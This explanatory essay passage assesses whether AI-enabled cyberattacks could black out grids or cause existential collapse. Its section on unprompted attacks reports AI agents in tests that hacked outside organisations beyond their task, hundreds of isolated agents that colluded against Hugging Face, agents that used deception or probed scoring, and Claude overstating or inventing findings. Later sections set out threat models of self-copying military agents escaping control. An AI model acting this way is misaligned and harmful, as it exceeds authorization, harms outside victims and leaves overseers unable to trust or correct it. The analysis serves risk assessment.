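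Amazon recorded an ARTEX campaign that came closer to running without people. The agents stole access keys for commercial AI models and used them to get the computing they needed to search for more keys. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", but it depended on other people's accounts with AI companies, which those companies could close. Amazon also could not verify the agents' reported successes outside its own decoy systems, and any false reports would mislead an attacker who wasn't checking them.

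The earlier landmark was a Chinese state espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They breached only several of them, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025), though some accounts imply that they got into all 30. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that human operators stepped in at four to six decision points per target.

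If the operators made every one of those decisions for 30 targets, they made between 120 and 180, few enough for a small team. So the campaign is good evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many, but weaker evidence that people had become unnecessary, since the 10 to 20 percent of the work they still did included choosing whom to attack and approving the important steps. Anthropic also said Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up results, so the hackers had to check its work.

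No criminal attack among these cases ran without a person in charge. South Korean police arrested seven people over a series of ARTEX thefts from more than 90 organisations, and Orange Cyberdefense's extortion records contain no fully automated case. Investigators could miss a fully automated attack, because they usually see what an attacker did but not who decided to do it. Still, criminals have little reason to remove themselves completely, because somebody has to choose a profitable victim and collect the money.

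Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects AI mainly to increase the number of attacks. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he attributes the coming rise to old weaknesses that attackers can now find on a vast scale, rather than to new methods that AI has invented. Attackers will not need new techniques while the old ones work, although the agents in Zero Energy did devise some of their own.

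### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, agents at three organisations, including AISI, attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests without being told to. AISI was comparing an old test range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs, and had given the agents access to the open internet. CyberScoop reports that agents took action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, all between 25 and 28 July, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

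The largest incident had happened two weeks earlier, from 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another cybersecurity test. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

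Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests with faulty set-ups, in incidents dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Mythos 5 had published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

In all three cases the agents were working on the challenge the testers had set, and investigators do not think they were trying to escape from people or gain power. METR concluded that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. Ikeda (2026) likewise argues in *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests* that the agents were not really thinking for themselves, though he regards their decision to use deception in the AISI runs as new.

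That explanation is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary goal from the testers was enough to make the agents pick victims themselves. A later AISI evaluation suggests that stronger models may do this more often. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked suppliers outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). Hacking tests may invite such behaviour more than other work does, so those percentages can't be assumed to hold for agents in general.

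These incidents were unauthorized actions, not a loss of control, because people could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. But that ability is much less useful when operators don't know they need to use it. Anthropic took months to discover some of its breaches, and OpenAI learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face only after the victim publicly disclosed the attack.

### Could agents take over much of the internet?

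Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI agents could take control of much of the internet. He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies and industry coordination on how fast to move. The Hugging Face attack lends his warning some support, since hundreds of agents cooperated against a target that nobody had given them. But they attacked only one company, for three days. To control much of the internet, agents would have to hold a very large number of networks while the owners tried to remove them.

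Professional network defenders give the strongest reasons for doubt. Robert Lee of Dragos regards such talk as a distraction, and Haigh's point about security teams concerns an ability that agents would need and have not shown. People also dispute how much companies exaggerate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, although Anthropic had presented its model as exceptionally dangerous. That is a good argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it also means that two companies had models this capable.

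Amodei's warning is a forecast, while Lee and Haigh mostly describe the present, so the evidence could support both. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy is a reason not to put much weight on what agents cannot do today, but the remaining obstacles may not all be overcome as quickly, especially where the obstacle is a person with access to the equipment.

An attack on infrastructure would not need to succeed everywhere. If agents had the same three in ten chance at each of 100 undefended plants as they had on Cooling Tower, they would succeed at about 30. Plants that used the same equipment might fail together, as the French supermarkets' refrigerators did. But to keep the plants out of action, the agents would have to continue at many sites after the staff had noticed them. None of the AISI ranges that agents have solved included operators who could disconnect the machinery and run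 it by hand, as Ukraine's engineers did.

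## Could an AI-enabled attack cut power to 100 million people for a week?

An AI-enabled attack probably could not do this yet, unless the attacker were one of a few powerful states that might manage it without AI. Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Centre for the Governance of AI, July 2026) examines what it would take for such an attack on the US grid to do $100 billion of damage. The main obstacle seems to be coordinating many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, and the report does not identify one hard technical problem that AI might solve for the attacker. Large numbers of AI agents might one day handle the coordination, but nobody has shown that they can.

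### From dollars to people without power

Van der Merwe estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is $1,000 per person, or about $143 a day. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports a similar estimate from the security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle, which put the cost of an outage at nearly $39 million a day for every 100,000 customers. A customer is a household or business with its own account, so if each one stands for two or three people, the cost is between $130 and $195 per person per day.

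The total is not far outside recent experience. Power cuts cost American customers $121 billion in 2024, according to Deloitte, and lasted 11 hours on average. But those losses were spread across the country over a full year. Most households can get through 11 hours without much trouble, and help can come from places that still have power. A week-long blackout across a third of the country would leave far fewer places able to help.

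In 2015, Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which hackers black out 15 US states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal reports that 93 million people lose power and that losses could reach a trillion dollars in the extreme version. Salmon (2026), in *Codific maps five cyber paths threatening power grids*, gives about $243 billion for the milder version, or around $2,600 per person, which is well over twice van der Merwe's figure. *Business Blackout* and van der Merwe's study probably differ in how long the power stays off and in how much of the later disruption they count. Lloyd's wrote its scenario to help insurers prepare for a bad case, so it is weak evidence of how likely the attack is. Tom Johansmeyer, who uses hurricanes as a comparison in *Lights Out* (2025), suspects that people fear a blackout by cyberattack more than the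 risk warrants.

Van der Merwe puts the $100 billion scenario at roughly 10,000 times the size of any cyberattack on a grid so far. Multiplying the number of people without power by the hours they go without it gives about the same ratio. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for one to six hours, and the table assumes 2.5 people per customer.

| Blackout | People | Hours | Person-hours | The scenario is larger by |
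|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion scenario | 100 million | 168 | 16.8 billion | – |
| Ukraine 2015, if everyone lost power for six hours | 560,000 | 6 | 3.4 million | 5,000 times |
| Ukraine 2015, if everyone lost power for one hour | 560,000 | 1 | 0.56 million | 30,000 times |

The attack wouldn't necessarily be 10,000 times as hard, because once a blackout starts to spread, it can reach millions more people without any further work by the attacker. The same reasoning doesn't apply to keeping the power off for a week.

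### Starting a blackout and keeping it going

Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. When a power line fails, the electricity it carried immediately shifts onto other lines. If those lines are already near their limits, they disconnect automatically to prevent damage, which shifts more electricity onto the remaining lines. Power stations may disconnect too. A fault in one place can therefore black out a whole region within minutes.

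UC Santa Cruz (2024) describes the outages in Ukraine as local blackouts that operators could fix on the spot before reconnecting to the main system, and as far less catastrophic than a collapse of the whole system. After a collapse, there may be no working grid nearby to reconnect to, so operators have to restart the system piece by piece while keeping supply and demand in balance.

Even so, operators can often restore power quickly, because automatic disconnection leaves most of the equipment intact. In April 2025, millions of people across Spain and Portugal lost power. It was back the next day, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), and the Spanish grid operator's early investigation found no sign of an intrusion. Even if the blackout had hit 50 million people for a full 24 hours, it would have totaled 1.2 billion person-hours, about 7 percent of van der Merwe's scenario.

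So an attacker who could cause a blackout like Spain's would still have to keep the power off for another six days. Van der Merwe considers two ways to do this. The attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

Physical damage can take much longer to repair than a shutdown, because someone has to build and deliver the replacement equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) warns that the United States lacks the factories to make some of its heaviest grid equipment, and that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 percent of essential components. A war with China might make spare parts hard to get even without a cyberattack. But grids have some spare capacity, so an attacker would have to damage a great many pieces of equipment to keep 100 million people without power.

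An attacker who sustains a cascade doesn't need to destroy anything, but has to keep repair crews from restoring power for a week. During that week, the crews know they are under attack and can work the switches by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did.

### Hundreds of targets and one plan

Both methods therefore involve many targets. For each one, someone has to get into a network, learn how the site works, stay hidden until the agreed moment and then deal with the staff's response. These tasks take different skills, and the attackers have to strike all the sites on the same day. The Council on Foreign Relations expects an attack on the grid to take months of planning, large resources and a team with broad expertise. In Ukraine in 2015, Russian attackers cut power at more than 50 local sites, all belonging to three companies. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025)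 traces the preparations as far back as May 2014, nineteen months before the attack.

The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the attackers in the Lloyd's scenario needed to take down only 10 percent of their targets to cause a widespread blackout. It also thinks security measures would be unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker.

Van der Merwe found that the limit on such an attack is the difficulty of doing many fairly ordinary things well at the same time. This is less comforting than it first appears, because no single test would show when AI had removed that limit. If the attack depended instead on one rare technical skill, AI companies could test their models for it and would have some warning.

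*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, argues that skilled labour has been the main constraint on the number of attacks and that frontier AI is removing that constraint. Computing costs would be a small obstacle. A typical run in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so three hundred such runs would cost about $50,000. If real power companies were a hundred times as expensive to attack, the total would be about $5 million.

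Agents can also organise themselves to some extent. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face without a person dividing up the work. Hackers using ARTEX have attacked more than 200 organisations in one campaign, so the number of targets alone would not rule out an attack on this scale.

But a blackout this large would require coordinated attacks, not just many of them. The ARTEX hackers could take whichever victims turned out to be vulnerable and ignore the rest. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, identifies this freedom as one reason AI may favour attackers. Defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can afford to use it on whatever part they pick. Someone who wants to black out 100 million people has less of this advantage, because enough of the right networks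 have to fail together, and the weakest ones in the country might not add up to a blackout.

Secrecy also gets harder as the number of intrusions grows. If each intrusion had a 1 percent chance of being discovered before the chosen day, and those chances were independent, an attacker with 200 intrusions would have an 87 percent chance of at least one being discovered. One discovery wouldn't necessarily expose the others, but it might prompt every power company in the country to search its systems. Agents that are copies of one model might all make the same mistake about how a plant will respond, and nobody can rehearse on the real grid to check.

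Experts disagree about whether changes to the grid will help attackers or defenders. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, says in McDonnell (2026), *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that a growing grid gives adversaries more to attack. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) argues that solar panels and batteries spread across the country could make the grid more resilient, because attackers would have to disrupt many more targets to black it out. Both could be right, since attackers may find it easier to disrupt part of the grid but harder to cut power to 100 million people, unless so many of the new devices share the same software that one attack reaches them all, as happened with the French supermarkets' refrigerators.

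AI agents will probably supply the labour for such an attack before they supply the skill and organisation. They already do much of the work of breaking in, but they have not shown that they can keep control of hundreds of sites while people try to restore them. Better models could reduce these limits.

### Who would be willing to do it

Van der Merwe thinks top-tier states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack without AI's help, and that the prospect of retaliation or escalation mostly holds them back outside active conflict. Even if AI made such an attack cheaper, the retaliation would be no milder, so he considers AI's effect on the overall risk from these states unclear.

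*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes the same restraint in one of its risk models. The attacker is among the world's most capable institutions and wants the option to knock out part of the US grid in a future crisis. It aims to cut off about a million customers, enough to cause billions of dollars in losses but not enough to make retaliation certain. At 2.5 people per customer, that is 2.5 million people, a fortieth of van der Merwe's blackout. These aims are the modellers' assumptions, not evidence of what any government intends, but they fit what governments have done so far. McDonnell reports that the United States has avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, though intruders may already be lying in wait.

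Deterrence works less well once a war has begun. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions reports that the United States used a cyberattack on the grid during its operation in Venezuela. The threat of retaliation may also fail to deter a government that expects to fall anyway or thinks nobody can identify it as the attacker.

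In an essay on AI and cybersecurity, Steve Newman argues that attacks on infrastructure have been limited because the states able to carry them out have held back. He worries more about groups with no reason for restraint, which may soon gain the same ability through AI. His argument is most convincing for terrorists. Criminals usually want a ransom, which would be hard to collect after blacking out a third of the United States. It is less clear how the argument applies to AI agents acting without authorization. They have no territory to retaliate against and might not respond to threats, but people may still be able to shut them down.

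The danger would therefore rise most if AI gave a state's attack capacity to a person or small group with nothing to lose. The coordination limit would also matter most in that case, because they would have the fewest people to do the work.

### Why a $10 billion attack is a better warning

AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Van der Merwe thinks the $100 billion attack is a poor threshold for costly safeguards against this scenario. An AI system that let less skilled people cut power to 100 million people would probably pose worse risks in other areas, so waiting for this threshold would delay safeguards too long. Crossing the threshold might change little for the strongest states.

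This seems right, since the ability to secretly coordinate hundreds of skilled tasks would be useful for many other terrible things. But it relies on somebody watching for them.

He suggests that $10 billion attacks might make more useful thresholds, because they appear to be qualitatively easier and not just smaller. The earlier arithmetic suggests one possible reason. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion is the cost of a blackout that hits 100 million people for about 17 hours, or 10 million people for a week. The 17-hour version is roughly a large cascade from which the grid recovers normally. The attacker would have to start it but wouldn't have to keep it going. (The real cost would not rise in such a straight line, since the first hours of an outage and the fifth day without power do different kinds of damage.)

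Safeguards tied to the lower figure would take effect earlier and cover attacks that more people could carry out. But neither figure is the threshold at which a blackout becomes existential. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of annual US output, and a country can recover from losing that much.

### Worms, which need no coordination

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, so its makers can release it once and reach millions of machines without running an operation against each. NotPetya spread this way. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), GovAI's companion to the grid report, studies worms that wipe, corrupt or encrypt data. It finds a much narrower obstacle than van der Merwe does. Attackers lack an "elite exploit", an exceptionally powerful tool for breaking into widely used software without any action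 by the victim.

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, two sets of attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. The attackers were evidently already able to do everything else involved in making a destructive worm.

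Both worms could have done far more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that modest changes to the code could have produced worst-case versions that caused on the order of $100 billion in damage. They also expect plenty of willing attackers. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of systems. The hackers stopped mainly because better security made it too hard.

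Cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed between July 2025 and January 2026, estimated what AI might add. They imagined an AI that anyone could download without safeguards and that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

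Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these are rough guesses. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Those dates now look too late, because they were given before Claude Mythos Preview showed how fast models were improving at this skill. Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had reached the level when they wrote, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. But they found it difficult to rule out that such a version would reach it.

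The coordination limit thus hardly applies to worms, and $100 billion of damage looks easier to cause with a worm than by attacking the grid. But a worm's makers give up control over where and when it spreads, so they cannot use it to pick the sites that would bring down a grid or to obstruct the people restoring one. The damage would be wiped computers and halted businesses scattered around the world, and many of the victims could rebuild from clean copies.

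AI might let computer worms adapt as they spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that uses AI agents to do this. According to Scientific American, older worms could only follow their designers' instructions, whereas this one can learn and does not depend on a single weakness. It ran only in an isolated virtual environment. If a worm like this worked on real networks, attackers could reach many different kinds of target without preparing for each one. That would remove a good part of the coordination problem, but they would still have to make the copies act together.

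### Agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think states will eventually build agents that do all of this and will then lose control of them. They define a military AI cyber agent as one that plans and carries out cyber operations without human direction. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed one.

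They compare software agents with armed robots. A robot that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, which limits the damage. A software agent needs neither and can also copy itself. A single copy in one data centre is fragile, but once copies have spread across many networks in many countries, defenders have to find every one, because any they miss can start the spread again. Removing such an agent completely, they say, might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

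They expect states to build these agents anyway and to aim them at infrastructure, because threatening another country's power and water is a way to coerce it. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys or cuts off the government. That would remove part of the restraint van der Merwe relies on, since no leader would be left to reconsider. States racing one another might deploy their agents before testing them properly.

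Dubber and Lazar concede that agents cannot yet make the final decisions in an attack reliably, and that running a model in pieces across distant machines would be slow and unstable, but they regard these as engineering problems. They answer the objection that such agents would be too brittle by arguing that computer networks follow clear rules and are easier for a machine to interpret than a battlefield. They also note that WannaCry and NotPetya did over $14 billion of damage even though neither program was intelligent. Defenders might not notice the copying, since thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without prompt detection.

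These replies deal better with survival than with coordination. Network traffic follows clear rules, but a power plant behaves much less regularly after something goes wrong, and an attacker has to understand that behaviour to keep the power off. Dispersal may even make coordination harder. Copies have to communicate to act together, and defenders can look for that communication. Dubber and Lazar also say that delays between distant machines limit how fast and how stealthily such an agent could operate. An agent that blacked out a continent would also shut down many of its own hosts.

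Self-copying could give an attacker more time. A human team has to strike before anyone finds it and may get only one chance. An AI agent that nobody could fully remove could fail, wait for months and try again, and the defenders would never be sure it was gone. This might cause many short blackouts over several years, with crews working by hand for longer each time because they no longer trusted their computers. It is unlikely to cause a single blackout lasting a week.

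## Could the loss of infrastructure kill everyone by itself?

The loss of infrastructure would almost certainly not kill everyone by itself. A worldwide loss of electricity that lasted for years could be the worst disaster in history, but hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, and many of them would survive. How many others would die is much less clear, because that depends mostly on whether food and water still reached the cities, and no modern blackout has tested this for long. It is also unclear whether the survivors would rebuild.

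### What people die of in blackouts

Hurricane Maria knocked out power across Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months to get it back. For most of a year the official death toll was 64. Researchers at George Washington University then estimated that 2,975 more people than usual had died by February 2018. A Harvard-led team surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498. Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so roughly one in 1,100 died by the first estimate and one in 700 by the second.

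The households in the Harvard survey went without electricity for 84 days on average and without running water for 68. They blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care, such as being unable to get medicines or run breathing machines.

During a severe cold spell in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, some for several days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, including 161 from cold, 19 from carbon monoxide poisoning and ten from fires. The poisonings often happened because people had tried to keep warm with generators, grills or cars. BuzzFeed News used a statistical analysis to estimate the true toll at around 700.

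The Iberian blackout of April 2025 affected far more people but lasted less than a day, in mild weather. Press reports linked it to at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. The causes were similar: generator fumes, a candle fire, and breathing equipment that stopped.

Hunger and thirst are almost absent from these lists. In each case, people outside the blackout could send food, fuel and repair crews, or the power came back before anyone needed them.

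A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If 3.3 million Puerto Ricans went without power for 84 days each, one person died for every 60,000 to 93,000 person-days of blackout, depending on which estimate of excess deaths is right. At the same rate, a year without power across the whole United States would kill between 1.3 and 2 million people, or about half a percent of the population. That would be a terrible toll, but it is surely too low for a blackout with no help from outside, since the rate comes from an island that ships were supplying throughout. (It also includes people killed by the hurricane itself, which pushes the other way.)

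### The claim that most Americans would die

The best-known higher figure is that a year-long blackout could kill 90 percent of Americans. It comes from people on the EMP Commission, which Congress set up in 2001 to study the threat from an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). An EMP is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the Earth, and it can damage electronics over a huge area.

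The figure has a weaker basis than its later use suggests. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a novel he had read before publication, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. He asked the Commission's chairman, William Graham, whether this was realistic, and Graham said he thought it was in the correct range. Graham added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million losing its infrastructure, but that around 30 million people could probably survive in a basically rural economy. The Commission's own report that year warned that many people might die, but gave no percentage. By 2017, Graham and the Commission's chief of staff, Peter Pry, were telling Congress that an EMP attack could kill up to 90 percent of Americans within a year.

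So the estimate is based on a comparison with the past, not on a model of food, water or disease. Thirty million is about the US population in 1860. But in 1900 the country had 76 million people, hardly any with electricity and none with modern tractors, so using that year instead would imply that 75 percent die. We also can't infer how many people would be dead in twelve months from the number a country can feed indefinitely, because stored food delays starvation and people change what they grow.

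Graham's argument about dependence was stronger. In 1900, the United States had millions of working horses, and more than a third of its workers farmed. Today fewer than 2 percent do, and most Americans live in towns where electric pumps supply the water. If a city lost its water, its residents would need it back before they could learn to farm.

The Electric Power Research Institute disputed the premise in 2019, concluding that an EMP could black out a region but probably wouldn't destroy many of the biggest transformers, so a nationwide blackout lasting years was unlikely. Power companies fund the institute and have an interest in avoiding expensive protection. Still, the premise is even harder to defend for a cyberattack, which usually leaves equipment intact. And even if the 90 percent figure were right, more than 30 million Americans would survive, along with most people in countries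 the attack did not touch.

### Harvests without industry

The loss would have to be global to put everyone at risk. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what would happen to the world's harvests if electrical failure stopped industry everywhere. It lists four possible causes: nuclear electromagnetic pulses, solar storms, a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work, and globally coordinated cyberattacks. It assumes the loss happens and does not estimate how likely any of these causes is to produce it.

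A year without power for everyone is a very large assumption for cyberattacks. Probably only a few states could cause even a week-long blackout for 100 million people, and this one would have to reach 80 times as many people and last 52 times as long.

The study covers wheat, rice, corn and soybeans, which supply 57 percent of the calories in the human diet. It fits a statistical model to maps of present-day yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, and then reduces or removes the inputs that depend on industry. In the first year, farmers still have stored diesel for their tractors, enough for a little over a year of farming, and about 12 percent of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, because some is always left over. After that, they have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticide, and work with cattle and manure.

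| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Crop yields fall most in the regions with the most industrialized farming. Average yields in North America fall by almost 48 percent once stocks run out, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75 percent. African yields fall by about 26 percent in both phases, because many farmers there use few industrial inputs.

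Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would be larger. Their model leaves out the supply of seed, for instance. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that companies produce each year, and saved seed yields less. An earlier estimate put the fall at 60 percent. The model also gives some odd results, such as rice yields rising by more than 10 percent without pesticides. It handles very low yields badly and has little data from much of Africa, so the encouraging result for African farmers, who matter most for human survival, is among its least reliable.

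Still, losing about half the harvest is very different from losing 90 percent. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55 percent of the calories in the world's crops, while animals eat 36 percent and most of the rest becomes fuel. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people would slaughter most livestock and switch to a mostly vegan diet. If nearly all the remaining harvest went to people, it could in principle provide almost as many calories as they get directly from crops today.

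That would require the grain to reach them, and the model assumes that some transport still works. Without transport, a farming region could have more wheat than it can use while a city 300 kilometres away starves. World food reserves normally last four to seven months, but much of that food is far from the people who would need it. Governments might make things worse by banning exports. Each ban gives other countries a reason to hoard, so people can go hungry even when there is enough food.

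Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, are more optimistic. They also modelled the loss of farm production after a worldwide electrical failure, but concluded that ways of making up for it without industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. Their conclusion is about what people could produce, and doesn't predict that governments and farmers would organise themselves in time.

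The two studies share an author, David Denkenberger, who works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that looks for ways to feed people after global catastrophes. Many of the emergency foods that ALLFED's researchers study, such as protein grown from natural gas, need factories, so they suit a volcanic winter better than a lasting loss of electricity. If industry is lost, Moersdorf and colleagues expect people to rely mainly on older ways of farming. They see the first year, while tractors still run, as the time to build wagons and hand tools and set up communications that do not need the grid.

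Research on the intermediate problem of getting food to people during a long power cut is newer. ALLFED's *Publications and reports* includes a model by Blouin and colleagues that links five kinds of infrastructure to the food supply and uses Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as its test case. A study ALLFED published in March 2025 examines whether people could convert ordinary vehicles to run on gas from wood and use them as small power stations for critical services. If this worked even in a minority of towns, some pumps and clinics could keep running while the main grid was down.

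These studies make it plausible that a global loss of industry would kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, mostly because food and water would stop reaching them. They give no reason to expect that everyone would die.

### From billions to thousands

Extinction demands a death rate that is easy to underestimate, because the last few decimal places represent a great many people.

| Share of humanity that dies | Survivors out of 8 billion |
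|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

A disaster has to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people to leave fewer than a few thousand alive. It also has to kill different kinds of people at each stage, because those who depend most on pumps, lorries and hospitals die first, and the survivors are increasingly people who never relied on them much. A death rate measured in cities is therefore a poor guide to how many herders would be alive ten years later.

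More than 700 million people have no electricity now, according to the International Energy Agency. If a blackout killed everyone else, those 700 million, almost 9 percent of humanity, would remain. Some of them buy fertiliser, medicine or imported food, and many would suffer from disease, fighting and the arrival of hungry people from the cities. But for humanity to die out, these dangers would have to reach nearly all of them, including farmers in remote highlands, herders who move with their animals, and islanders who fish from small boats. These groups aren't all vulnerable to the same dangers. Distance also helps protect them from what happens to the others, since an epidemic or an army can't easily reach an island after the ships have stopped.

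Food would also be less of a problem for a very small number of survivors. Reserves that would have fed 8 billion people for four months would be enough to feed 800,000 for more than 3,000 years, so the survivors would be limited by how far they were from the food and how quickly it spoiled.

The number of people needed for a recovery depends on what has to recover. For genetics, the biologist Ian Franklin proposed an old rule of thumb that a population needs 50 breeding adults to avoid the worst inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long run. These figures are for idealised adults who mix freely and have similar numbers of children, so a real population would have to be several times larger. A disputed genetic study by Hu and colleagues (2023) estimated that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 900,000 years ago and stayed near that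 level for more than 100,000 years. If that is roughly right, a few thousand people can be enough for the species to survive.

The survivors would have to be able to find each other, though. Eight thousand people could survive together in one valley but might die out if they were scattered on separate coasts in 400 groups of 20. A population large enough to have healthy children can also be too small to keep its skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the few thousand inhabitants of Tasmania lost complex techniques after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because too few people were left to learn from. Other anthropologists dispute this interpretation. Modern survivors could look up facts in books, but practical skills such as shoeing a horse are hard to learn without someone who has done it before.

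Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument for this last step, and nobody seems to have made one for the loss of infrastructure alone. Something else, such as the cold and darkness of a nuclear winter, would have to kill the people who can live without infrastructure.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

A collapse that left millions of people alive would be existential only if they never recovered. One reason to expect recovery is that people developed farming independently in several parts of the world, and complex societies followed, which suggests that neither was a fluke. Survivors would also start with much more than the first farmers had, including domesticated crops and animals, libraries, enormous quantities of refined metal, and small farms where people still know how to work without machines.

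Industry is a harder case, because it arose independently only once, in Britain. Its early growth relied on coal that people could dig up without advanced machines, and people have since burned much of the most accessible fuel. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks civilisation would probably recover even from enormous losses, but he regards this loss of accessible fuel as one of the main obstacles. In the essay *Out of the Ashes* (2015), Lewis Dartnell suggests that a society in a favourable place might be able to industrialise again using charcoal, water and wind instead of fossil fuels, but that it would be much slower and more difficult.

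A collapse caused by a cyberattack would be easier to recover from than most, because it would leave the mines, dams, workshops and most of the machines standing, along with many of the people who know how to use them. Large transformers take one to two years to make even when industry is working, so replacing thousands after a solar storm or an EMP could be very slow, but many would still work after a cyberattack. Survivors might begin with a single hydroelectric dam that staff could run by hand, supply one town, and expand from there. They would have to do this before the equipment rusted and the engineers died, so the advantage would shrink over a few decades.

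Survivors would also have many chances to rebuild, since a mammal species typically lasts around a million years. Even if they had only a 1 percent chance of rebuilding an industrial society in any given century, independent of other centuries, they would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within 10,000 years and a more than 99 percent chance within 50,000.

Someone who expects the collapse to be permanent will reply that the chances of recovery in each century are not independent. If the survivors fail in one century because they have no accessible fuel, they will lack it in the next century too. The disagreement is therefore about whether some obstacle to recovery would last as long as people did. Depleted fuel is the best candidate, but although it makes recovery slower and harder, no one has shown that it makes recovery impossible. The remaining risk of an irreversible collapse is probably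 small, and much smaller for a cyberattack than for a disaster that also ruined the land.

### Many smaller shocks

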